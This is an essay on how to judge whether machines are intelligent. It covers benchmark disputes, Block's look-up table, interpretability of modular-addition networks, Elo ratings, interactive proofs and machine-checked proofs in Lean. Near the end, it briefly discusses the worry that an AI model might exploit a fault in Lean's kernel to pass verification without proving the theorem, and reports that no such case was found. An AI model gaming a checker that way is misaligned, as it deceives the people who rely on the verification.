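In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported that people were better than language models at sentences with clauses nested inside one another, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". The difficulty is to match "are" with "keys" despite the nouns in between. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen only the test sentences. Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the models' prompts to make up for this. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any tested on humans. The examples may have taught the models the task, but the training may have done the same for the people.

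The second dispute is harder to settle. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat the average person at letter puzzles. For instance, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO becomes MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave models similar puzzles with the alphabet in a new order, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the altered puzzles require counting along an unfamiliar sequence, which the models did badly unless they could run a computer program.

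Whether this is a good excuse depends on whether counting is part of the ability in question. Millière and Rathkopf point out that people also have to keep track of how far they have moved through the new alphabet, but can look back at it as they go. A tester can separate counting from analogy by asking only which letter comes two places after K in the new order. A model that gets this wrong has trouble counting, but if it gets this right and still fails the puzzle, Webb and colleagues' explanation would not cover the failure.

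In June 2025 researchers at Apple started a louder argument with *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small towers but failed completely by about ten discs, which take 1,023 moves. The researchers described this as a collapse in the models' reasoning.

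Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus listed as a co-author. Lawsen pointed out that the models had to write out every move, and that the solutions for the tallest towers were longer than the maximum length of an answer. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, the models wrote one. Some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles also had no solution.

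The last complaint is decisive, because failing an impossible puzzle shows nothing about a model's ability. The complaint about length is weaker. If each move takes about ten tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, then the 1,023 moves take about 10,000 tokens. The models could use up to 64,000, so length cannot explain why they failed at ten discs. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi also appear in many textbooks, so a model could reproduce one without being able to work through the moves. Even when the Apple researchers put the solution method in the prompt, the models failed at about the same size.

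A better excuse is that even a small chance of error at each move adds up. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.999, its chance of making 1,023 moves without a mistake is 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%. At 0.99, the chance is about 1 in 30,000. A model that is very reliable at each step can therefore seem to collapse as the puzzle grows. In November 2025, researchers at Cognizant's AI laboratory tested a remedy in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used separate calls to a small language model for each move and caught mistakes by voting. The system solved a tower of 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error.

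That success belongs to the system of many calls and votes and does not show that one model could do the same alone. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) stresses that an ability missing from a bare model may appear once software around it provides memory or checks its work. GPT-6 Astra's higher score on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter is another example. Anyone who says a machine "cannot" do a task should specify which system they mean.

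### Comparing machines with ideal people

The Apple paper didn't test people. Few people could write down 1,023 moves without a mistake, and many would give up. It is therefore odd to treat the models' failure as a sign that they lack something people have, even if their performance wasn't good.

Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this kind of mistake "anthropofabulation", which means scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence. Buckner argues that researchers have examined machines' scores sceptically but paid little attention to how they choose and score the human side of the comparison. Firestone gives the example of Brain-Score, which rates how brainlike machines are, partly by how closely their behaviour matches human results. A small child would almost certainly get a low behavioural score, despite having a human brain.

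People would also do worse in practice than in theory at arithmetic in base 9, where 7 + 5 = 13 because 13 means one nine and three ones. Most adults would be slow and make many mistakes, at least without paper and some practice. Van Duijn and colleagues report that models do dramatically worse on unfamiliar versions of familiar tasks like this one. If a drop in performance proved that a machine had never understood addition, it would prove the same about most adults.

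But a machine's failure can still be evidence that it lacks competence, even though people make mistakes too. GPT-4 could decode a simple cipher 51% of the time when the message was a likely English sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. People are also influenced by what they expect to read, which is why they miss typing errors. Van Duijn and colleagues still think this gap is larger than one would expect from a system with a robust understanding of the task. Later reasoning models do much better at such tasks, though they also do worse on unlikely messages than on likely ones.

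### When an excuse is legitimate

A dowser who fails to find water in a controlled test can always blame the sceptics watching. Defenders of a machine can likewise blame any failure on the prompt, the software or the time limit, and if they always do, no test can count against the machine.

A legitimate excuse for failure lets us predict what will happen when someone removes the obstacle. Lampinen's excuse did this, because the models succeeded once they had examples. If answer length explained the failures on the tower puzzle, the models would have solved every tower whose solution fitted within the limit, but they did not.

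The prediction can also show exactly what a failure means. Models that have learned in training that A is B often cannot answer when asked who or what B is. For example, a model might name a celebrity's mother but fail to name the celebrity when given the mother. But van Duijn and colleagues report that models have no difficulty when the facts are in the prompt. The problem is therefore that models cannot reliably retrieve what they learned, rather than that they do not understand how the relation works in reverse.

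The obstacle also has to be separate from the ability being tested, as Millière and Rathkopf require of auxiliary task demands. A calculator is fair help in a test of analogies, but not in a test of mental arithmetic. The help must not supply the answer either: after Beck raised the string, the gibbon still had to pull it.

Testers who try many prompts should also allow for luck. On a test of five yes-or-no questions, a machine that guesses has a 1 in 32 chance of getting them all right. If a sympathetic tester tries 50 different wordings of the prompt, and the machine guesses afresh each time, the chance of at least one perfect score is about 80%. It would be a mistake to report that score as the machine's hidden competence. The tester should use one set of questions to choose the best wording, then test that wording on a new set.

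A failure is much better evidence that an animal lacks a competence if it persists in a fair test. Chimpanzees who grow up among English speakers do not learn to speak, but this may only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. In the 1970s, researchers tried to teach American Sign Language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who lived with a human family. Nim learned some signs and short phrases, but never the grammar that lets a signer combine them into complex sentences. Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. The conclusion is safer still if limited to Nim, since he was only one chimpanzee and, as with the elephants, removing one obstacle may leave others in place.

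## Does it matter how a machine gets the right result?

A student who copies a neighbour's exam answers can get full marks without knowing the subject. Machines can also do well for reasons that have little to do with the ability people want to test. Few people would defend the student, but they disagree about which of a machine's methods count as cheating and whether a method is suspect just because humans do not use it.

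### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass an hour-long Turing test by looking up every reply. A person can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. A large team of programmers lists every conversation in which one side's replies are always sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence of that conversation. After the interrogator's next sentence, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

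Block also describes a version that stores the replies as a branching tree. If the interrogator has k possible remarks at each of n turns, the programmers must write

k + k² + … + kⁿ

replies. With ten possible remarks and three turns, that makes 1,110, which a patient person could write in a few weeks. Nobody would think that the resulting program understood anything. Block thinks a bigger tree makes no difference and that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it.

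Block attacks a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. The machine has that capacity for an hour but lacks intelligence, so the definition is wrong. Matching behaviour therefore does not logically guarantee intelligence, though it may still be good evidence of it. The example also does not show what intelligence requires. Block says only that it takes a certain "richness" of information processing, and wishes he could say more. He adds that someone without a theory of life can still refute a definition that counts paper clips as alive.

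When a critic accuses him of changing the meaning of "intelligent", Block replies with the story of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. He plays Black against one and White against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. People who discover this stop calling Jones a genius, but they have not changed what they mean by "genius". Block says the machine would be just as unintelligent even if it had copied no one. If a cosmic accident had produced the same recordings, without any programmers, the machine would still only be looking things up.

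### Whether the table's size matters

Block's machine could not exist in practice. He supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replies that a definition has to hold in every possible case, so an imaginary machine is enough to refute it.

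Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts Block's logic but thinks it does little damage to Turing's test. Shieber says that opponents of the test compare intelligence to a cold, which has a hidden cause and which a child can fake to get out of school, while its defenders compare it to fluency in Italian. Nobody could fake fluency through an hour of perfect conversation in Italian, because fluency means being able to hold such a conversation.

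Shieber proposes adding to the definition that a machine must not need storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block had answered that any such condition concerns the machine's inner workings and so concedes his point. Shieber replies that behaviour can show whether a real machine meets the condition, because a complete table would not fit in the universe. Judges also don't have to try every conversation. If a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance that it will succeed in more than 75% of a random sample of k is less than

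e^(−k/16)

This is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

The calculation assumes that judges choose conversations at random, but real judges do not. Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk, so a machine with good replies to common openings would do much better with them than in randomly chosen conversations. Block suggests such a machine, with a fairly small table and some of the tricks used by the early chatbot ELIZA. It might do as well as most people, who would get bored and ramble during a long test. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) maintains that the argument must concern an exhaustive table, not a vaguely imagined set of tricks. That seems fair, since nobody can know in advance that the tricks would work.

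The table's size therefore doesn't affect the logical argument, but it matters a great deal when weighing the evidence. A real machine that passes a long and unpredictable test is not a complete look-up table, though it might still be something cruder than a mind.

### What the origin of an answer adds

Chen and colleagues want to judge machines by their behaviour, as we judge other people. Tim Maudlin, replying on Daily Nous in February 2026, objects that we also know where other people's behaviour comes from. When a person answers well, we know that a human brain produced the answer, and we can often rule out help from a phone. Maudlin compares this to buying an apple. Shoppers can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but they would need to check more closely if they knew that many people had spent years making imitation apples and that the shop might stock them.

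Suppose that someone who understands a subject answers a hard question well 90% of the time, and that an unaided person who doesn't understand it manages this 10% of the time. If we start out undecided, one good answer raises the probability of understanding to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

Now suppose that a machine without understanding could still answer well 60% of the time, because it has read so many similar answers. The same answer then raises the probability only to

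0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

Maudlin is right that there is nothing biased about treating the two answers differently.

But a machine that proves a theorem nobody has proved before cannot have copied the proof, so its training data is a less plausible explanation of its success. When another commenter asked whether any performance could convince him by itself, Maudlin said no and cited the look-up table. The table shows that output can never be logical proof of intelligence, but people rarely have logical proof of anything about one another's minds either. Maudlin also thinks it no longer matters that the table would be larger than the visible universe, because language models are unintelligent systems that produce mostly good output without being that large. This argument assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

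The fruit comparison is also misleading in one respect. Whether an apple grew on a tree is a fact about its history, so even a perfect imitation did not grow on one. But Maudlin's own account of intelligence is about how a system works, since it holds that we call others intelligent when we think they do something similar enough to what we do. A system's history is then indirect evidence of how it works, and matters less if we can examine its workings directly.

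### Martians and other chauvinisms

Block also worried about people who would reject a mind because it works in an unfamiliar way. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), he calls a theory of mind liberal if it attributes mental states to things that lack them, and chauvinist if it denies mental states to things that have them. A theory that identifies mental states with brain states is chauvinist if some creatures have minds but no brains. Functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causes and effects, allows such creatures to have minds. But it also seems to attribute a mind to a body controlled by tiny men in its head, who each follow one simple rule and together make it act like you. Tying the theory more closely to human psychology could exclude this case, but it might also exclude minds with a different psychology. Block argues that no version of functionalism avoids both faults.

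In his 1981 paper, Block applies this worry to intelligence. He imagines that we trade with Martians, read their journals and enjoy their films, and then learn that their minds process information quite differently from ours. For example, we might reason directly in English, while they first translate every sentence into a logical language. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians had never been intelligent. This is consistent with his view that the look-up machine isn't intelligent, because he can rule out one way of producing the right answers without requiring every intelligent being to think as we do.

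Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for a similar mistake about language models, which is to assume that a model lacks real competence if it does a task as well as people but by a different method. They would call a network competent at addition if it had learned a general method of adding, even one that no human uses, but not a giant table of sums, because the table could not answer a sum that was missing from it.

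### Addition by rotation

Researchers have found something close to this in networks trained on modular addition. To work out that 10 + 3 = 1 on a twelve-hour clock, most people would add the numbers to get 13 and then subtract 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to do such sums on a "clock" with 113 numbers. They gave it the answers for 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs. The network soon got those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all the others right too.

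Nanda and colleagues examined the network's internal numbers and found that it turns addition into rotation. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains the idea with a clock face, on which each hour is 30°. Adding 10 and 3 means turning through 300° and then another 90°. The total is 390°, a full circle plus 30°, so the answer is 1.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

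cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

Ten o'clock has a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of −0.866, and three o'clock has a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1. Putting these into the identities gives 0.866 and 0.5, which are the cosine and sine of 30°. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the result. One o'clock scores 1, two o'clock scores 0.866 and seven o'clock scores −1, so the network outputs one o'clock.

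With 113 numbers around a single circle, neighbours would be only about 3° apart, and a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network therefore uses five circles, with each number 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps around from the one before, depending on the circle. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2. Removing the components for these circles reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing the other components instead improved it slightly.

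Hardly anyone adds in this way, yet the method works for the roughly 8,900 pairs whose answers the network never saw. That supports Millière and Rathkopf, but the method is general only within narrow limits. The network cannot switch to a clock with 114 numbers, as a child who understood clocks could. A table of all 12,769 answers would give the same outputs and fit easily on a phone, but the network differs from the table because it computes most of the answers without having been shown them.

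Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in a network's design can lead it to learn a different method, which they call Pizza. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. If two pairs have the same sum, their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock and that of 10 and 6 lies towards 8 o'clock, directly opposite. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. When the researchers left a Pizza network with only one of its circles, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. A network using the Clock method got every sum right with three circles. Neither method is much like the way people add, but researchers could establish which was more reliable without having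 to judge which was more human.

An unfamiliar method can also seem messier than it is. Networks that had learned modular multiplication appeared to use a dense mixture of frequencies, which researchers took as a sign that their method was less intelligible. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the mixture appeared because the networks had been analyzed with a mathematical tool suited to addition. The networks arrange numbers by their exponents as powers of a single number, which turns multiplication into addition. For example, on a clock with seven numbers, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth power, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives 12, and subtracting 7 also leaves 5.

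### Whether a known mechanism leaves room for intelligence

Some critics think that knowing how a machine works is a reason not to call it intelligent. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind works, and we have no alternative explanation for what people do. But engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically predicting the next token. He thinks this mechanism explains their behaviour without any appeal to understanding. To establish AGI, he writes, researchers would need evidence that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for what it does.

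Vannacci's reasoning works well for ELIZA. As Block describes it, the program ranked key words, with "father" above "everybody", so it would answer "My father is afraid of everybody" with one of its stock questions about fathers. Anyone with the list of rules could predict ELIZA's replies, including the silly ones. Saying that ELIZA also understood families would add nothing to an explanation of its replies.

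*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) makes the point that next-token prediction explains much less about a language model, because it describes what the model learned to do and not how it does it. The addition networks illustrate this. Nanda and colleagues' network had the same objective throughout training, but first memorised answers and later calculated them. Zhong and colleagues' networks learned different methods from the same sums. Knowing that all of these networks learned to give the right answer does not tell us which of them will have trouble with 1 + 7.

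Beckmann and Queloz also describe a pattern of activity inside the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers fixed this activity at ten times its usual maximum, the model produced replies in which it identified itself as the bridge. A tally of which words follow which would not explain this. But such models also repeat memorised passages and rely on shallow correlations, so Beckmann and Queloz recommend asking which mechanism a model uses for a particular task.

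Suppose neuroscientists could explain everything a mathematician says by the firing of neurons. By Vannacci's reasoning, this known mechanism would be a sufficient explanation, so we would no longer have grounds for calling the mathematician intelligent. Vannacci's best reply is that we got the concept of intelligence from people, so a complete theory of the brain would reveal what intelligence is rather than show that we lack it. Block makes a similar point when a critic asks what he would say if humans turned out to work by look-up. He answers that if "intelligence" refers to whatever humans do, he would have to admit that his look-up machine was intelligent.

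But if a full explanation of the brain can explain intelligence, so can a full explanation of a machine. Presumably some mechanism fully accounts for everything any machine does, so Vannacci's test would exclude all machines once engineers understood them, although he says AGI is possible in principle. A more modest rule would keep what is right in his argument: we should not credit a machine with understanding if a simpler account predicts its successes and failures equally well.

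### A standard for people and machines

Block, Millière and Rathkopf all reject the look-up table without requiring a machine to work as people do. Their arguments suggest judging any system by whether it succeeds on new cases, does so efficiently, and keeps succeeding when irrelevant details change.

Testing on new cases can expose simple memorisation. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 cannot give the answer to 13 × 12. But testers often don't know which cases are new to a language model, because they don't know everything in its training data. Block's machine never meets a new case during its hour of conversation, but it would have no reply in the sixty-first minute. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against Block that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.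 A difference in behaviour might appear in that sixty-first minute. Block would reply that people cannot talk forever either, and that explaining why their limits differ from the machine's requires describing how their minds work.

Economy can be measured, at least for tables. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gives a table with m answers of b bits each an intelligence density of

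log₂ m / (m × b)

A table of 1,024 ten-bit answers scores about 0.001, and doubling the number of answers roughly halves the score. A table big enough to cover every 100-word conversation scores almost zero. That low score is right for Block's machine, but economy alone would also favour the wrong systems. One line of code can add on a 113-number clock with far less machinery than Nanda and colleagues' network, and nobody would call it more intelligent. People also learn multiplication tables by heart without becoming less intelligent. Economy is therefore more useful as a sign that a learner has found a pattern than as a measure of intelligence.

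The Pizza method is not robust with only one circle. Testers have to decide which changes should make no difference, and they should try the same changes on people, since most adults would also make mistakes after a switch to base 9.

This standard applies to one competence at a time. A network can meet it for modular addition and be incapable of anything else, so judging general intelligence also requires a choice of tasks. Some philosophers would say that a machine could meet the standard for every task and still not be intelligent. In 1981 Block suggested that a computer simulating all of a person's neurons would arguably lack intelligence, although it could presumably handle new situations as well as the person. According to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that this went too far. Anyone who still thinks the simulation lacks intelligence needs to explain what it lacks other than being human.

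### The AI effect

People often stop calling a skill intelligent once a machine has it, a habit known as the "AI effect". The AI historian Pamela McCorduck noticed that whenever a computer did something that had seemed to need thought, critics replied that it was not really thinking. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that we redraw the limits of "real intelligence" to keep humans distinctive, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Chess, once a proxy for thinking, suddenly mattered less after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

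The change of mind about chess was at least partly reasonable. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter had predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and imagined it refusing a game because it would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue won without being able to talk at all, which showed that excellent chess does not require general intelligence and is therefore poor evidence of it in a machine.

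The argument becomes biased when someone reasons that because machines are not intelligent, any task a machine can do does not need intelligence. This assumes from the start that machines are not intelligent, so it would dismiss any skill a machine acquired. The argument about Deep Blue instead relies on separate evidence that the program lacked other abilities. It also accepts that Deep Blue played chess well, which is hard to deny given that it beat Kasparov.

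In Scientific American, Deni Ellis Béchard quotes a friend who thinks most people in 1995 would have considered today's AI humanlike in intelligence. They might well have, but they would also have assumed that anything so fluent could do the other things a fluent person can, such as remember yesterday's conversation. When we learn that a machine lacks one of those abilities, we have good reason to conclude less from its fluency. Critics who now say that research mathematics never needed intelligence should likewise name an ability that the machines doing it lack, and give evidence of that lack beyond the fact that they are machines.

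## Judging work beyond the judge's own ability

People sometimes have to judge work they could not have produced, and a brilliant decision can look the same to them as a mistake. When a senior doctor leaves out a test that a medical student would have ordered, the student cannot tell whether the doctor had a reason to skip it or forgot it. People are in the student's position whenever a machine does something no expert would have done.

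How well people can judge work beyond their own ability depends mostly on what they can check. A spectator who does not understand a chess game can still see who won, and anyone with a calculator can confirm a factorisation by multiplying. If a machine forecasts elections, a judge may at first be able to check only whether its forecasts contradict each other. A judge can check almost nothing about advice on how to run a country for the next thirty years until it is too late to choose another adviser.

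### Move 37

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Strong players usually avoid this move because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the edge.

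Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank commentating in English, found the move very strange, and his co-commentator Chris Garlock said he had thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier, decided after some thought that the move was beautiful and that no human would have played it. AlphaGo won the game and later the match, four games to one.

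DeepMind trained a network in AlphaGo on human games to predict the next move. David Silver, who led the project, reported that this network put the chance of a human playing move 37 at about 1 in 10,000. The program played it anyway because its search through possible continuations rated it highly.

The famous one-in-10,000 figure measures how unusual AlphaGo's move was, not how good it was. Most moves that a strong player would make once in 10,000 games are terrible. AlphaGo's win doesn't prove the move was good either, since the winner of a game can make mistakes. Commentators who came to admire the move had seen how the stone helped AlphaGo later, but they also knew that AlphaGo had won, which makes its moves easier to see as beautiful.

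### Ranking players above every human

A spectator can compare chess players by counting wins over many games instead of judging their moves. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score 1/1.1, or about 0.91, points per game. If the best human is rated 2800 and engine A scores 91% against that player, engine A's rating is 3200. If engine B scores 91% against engine A, its rating is 3600, and the formula predicts that it would score 99% against the human. This calculation requires no understanding of either engine's play, and the scale has no upper limit, unlike scores that stop at a human baseline.

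DeepMind used such ratings for programs that had surpassed human players. In 2017 it gave a rating of 4,858 to AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 online games in a row against professionals, and 5,185 to its successor, AlphaGo Zero. The 327-point gap implies that Zero would win about 87 games in 100 against Master, and it won 89 in a 100-game match.

The method assumes that strength is a single quantity, so that a player who beats the champion would also beat the players the champion beats, but this is not always true. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes programs trained to attack KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. The attackers won more than 97% of their games by getting KataGo to make serious blunders, yet human amateurs could beat the attackers. Elo ratings cannot represent a circle in which amateurs beat the attackers,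 the attackers beat KataGo and KataGo beats the amateurs. A rating therefore predicts results well against ordinary opponents but poorly against an opponent who has studied the player's weaknesses.

A rating can also give someone a reasonable belief about a stronger player they don't understand. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into the difficulty of understanding a stronger mind early in his career, when he proposed a story about a superhumanly intelligent character. The editor John W. Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. An author would have to be equally clever to work out exactly what such a character would do.

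Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, applied the point to chess in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell Garry Kasparov's moves from those of a lesser grandmaster, so his best guess at the next move would be the same for both. But he can still predict that Kasparov will win. His belief that Kasparov is better is a claim about how the game will end, and it could turn out to be false. To make that prediction, he has to know what Kasparov is trying to achieve and be able to recognise it when it happens, which is easy for checkmate but much harder for a goal like good government.

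### Finding an answer and checking it

Some single answers are also easy to judge, because checking them takes much less work than finding them. Factoring 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions, the last by 83, while checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The gap grows quickly with the size of the number. In 2020 a team factored a 250-digit number called RSA-250, using about as much computation as one processor core could do in 2,700 years. A laptop can multiply the two factors in a fraction of a second.

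In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of someone at Meta trying to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But if a machine produced a list of names, a clerk could check it by looking up 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 friendships.

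The P versus NP problem is the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most experts believe the answer is no. If they are right, there will always be problems where a weak judge can recognise that a far stronger solver has succeeded.

But the clerk can check an answer only if it comes with a list of names. If the machine reports that no such group exists, it has no list to offer, and the clerk seems to have to trust the report.

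### How a weak judge can question a strong one

Interactive proofs, which computer scientists began to study in the 1980s, can sometimes let a judge check a claim without trusting whoever makes it. The judge asks questions that are easy to answer if the claim is true but impossible to answer reliably if it is false.

Suppose that Ben is colour-blind and has two balls that look identical to him. Anna tells him that one is red and the other green. He can test her as follows:

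1. Ben holds a ball in each hand and lets Anna see them.
2. He puts his hands behind his back and secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls.
3. He shows her the balls again, and she has to say whether he swapped them.
4. They repeat this 20 times, and Ben believes her only if she is right every time.

If the colours differ, Anna will always be right. If they are the same, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. So if she is right all 20 times, Ben has excellent evidence of a difference he cannot see.

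Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson applied this idea to networks of points and lines. A judge checks a powerful machine's claim that two networks are different, meaning that no renaming of the points would turn one into the other. The judge secretly picks one of the two, shuffles the names of its points and asks the machine which one it was. If the networks were the same apart from the names, the machine could only guess.

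Around 1990 Fortnow, with Carsten Lund, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, found a more elaborate protocol for checking huge calculations. Adi Shamir then showed that such protocols exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it takes an astronomical amount of time. Such problems include working out who wins some board games on very large boards. In principle a machine could convince a judge that White has a winning strategy in such a game, although the judge could never follow the strategy.

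These protocols show that judges don't always have to be as able as those they judge. But the protocols only work on exact mathematical claims, and nobody knows how to turn "this is a wise policy" into one. The prover may also have to do an impossible amount of computation to answer the judge's questions.

### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics became the main test of how people judge work beyond their own ability in the autumn of 2026, when AI systems produced proofs faster than mathematicians could read them. On November 23 Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s, and OpenAI released another the same day.

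The conjecture concerns two quantities that anyone can calculate from a small square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d,

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For larger tables, the permanent is still the determinant with all its minus signs changed to plus. This small change seemed to make it enormously harder to compute. Computers can find the determinant of an n by n table in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of n. The new proofs establish that no fixed power is enough for the permanent, if the only operations allowed are addition and multiplication. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must grow at least roughly like

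2^((log n)^(4/3))

and OpenAI's gives the same formula with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Since n^c = 2^(c log n), Anthropic's bound overtakes n^c once (log n)^(1/3) is greater than c, if we ignore a constant. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, which is far more, so the true difficulty of the permanent is still open.

Scott Aaronson, also a complexity theorist, wrote about the result the next day, and introduced a comparison of the two proofs with "From what little I understand so far". Yet he and Fortnow could already judge its importance. Fortnow called it the most important result of the year in their field and explained why it does not settle P versus NP, since circuits that only add and multiply may be much weaker than ordinary computers. Aaronson raised his confidence that P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%. Neither had found such a proof himself, but judging its importance took a different skill,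 that of knowing which other questions it bears on.

They could largely take the proof's correctness for granted because both companies had supplied it in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking. Aaronson considers this a much higher standard than journals normally demand.

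Machine checking can help even a proof's own author. In 2019 Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, wrote a proof so convoluted that he was not certain it was right. He asked Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London whether it could be checked in Lean, according to Quanta Magazine (2021).

The kernel is software and can have faults. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding such faults, and some people began to worry that a model might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports no case of a model trying this without being asked. Lean's developers recommend running several independent checkers, since two programs are unlikely to have the same bug. One of the new checkers, con-leche, comes with a proof that its method is sound. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote both the checker and the proof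 under Joachim Breitner's supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. So people now partly rely on an AI-written checker to judge AI-written proofs, but they do not have to trust the AI that wrote the checker.

### Proving the right thing

Lean guarantees that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but somebody still has to decide whether the statement means what people think it means. Buzzard gives a two-line example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless programmer might write this in Lean for all natural numbers, which would make it false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept this as a statement, but would not accept any proof of it.

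Other mismatches are harder to spot. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Buzzard, in about 38 of those the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did. One paper claims to prove a 1960 conjecture in commutative algebra, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, was a better case. On November 20, Levent Alpöge released a proof, written with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. He had not yet mastered all the surrounding mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the result because the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts had vetted before the proof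 existed.

*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes how that version also once needed attention, because an early form of it depended on the value of the zeta function at 1. Mathematicians leave zeta undefined there, but Lean has to give it some value, and nobody had chosen one deliberately. If the value had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. Two mathematicians showed that the value was about −0.98, and the current statement excludes 1.

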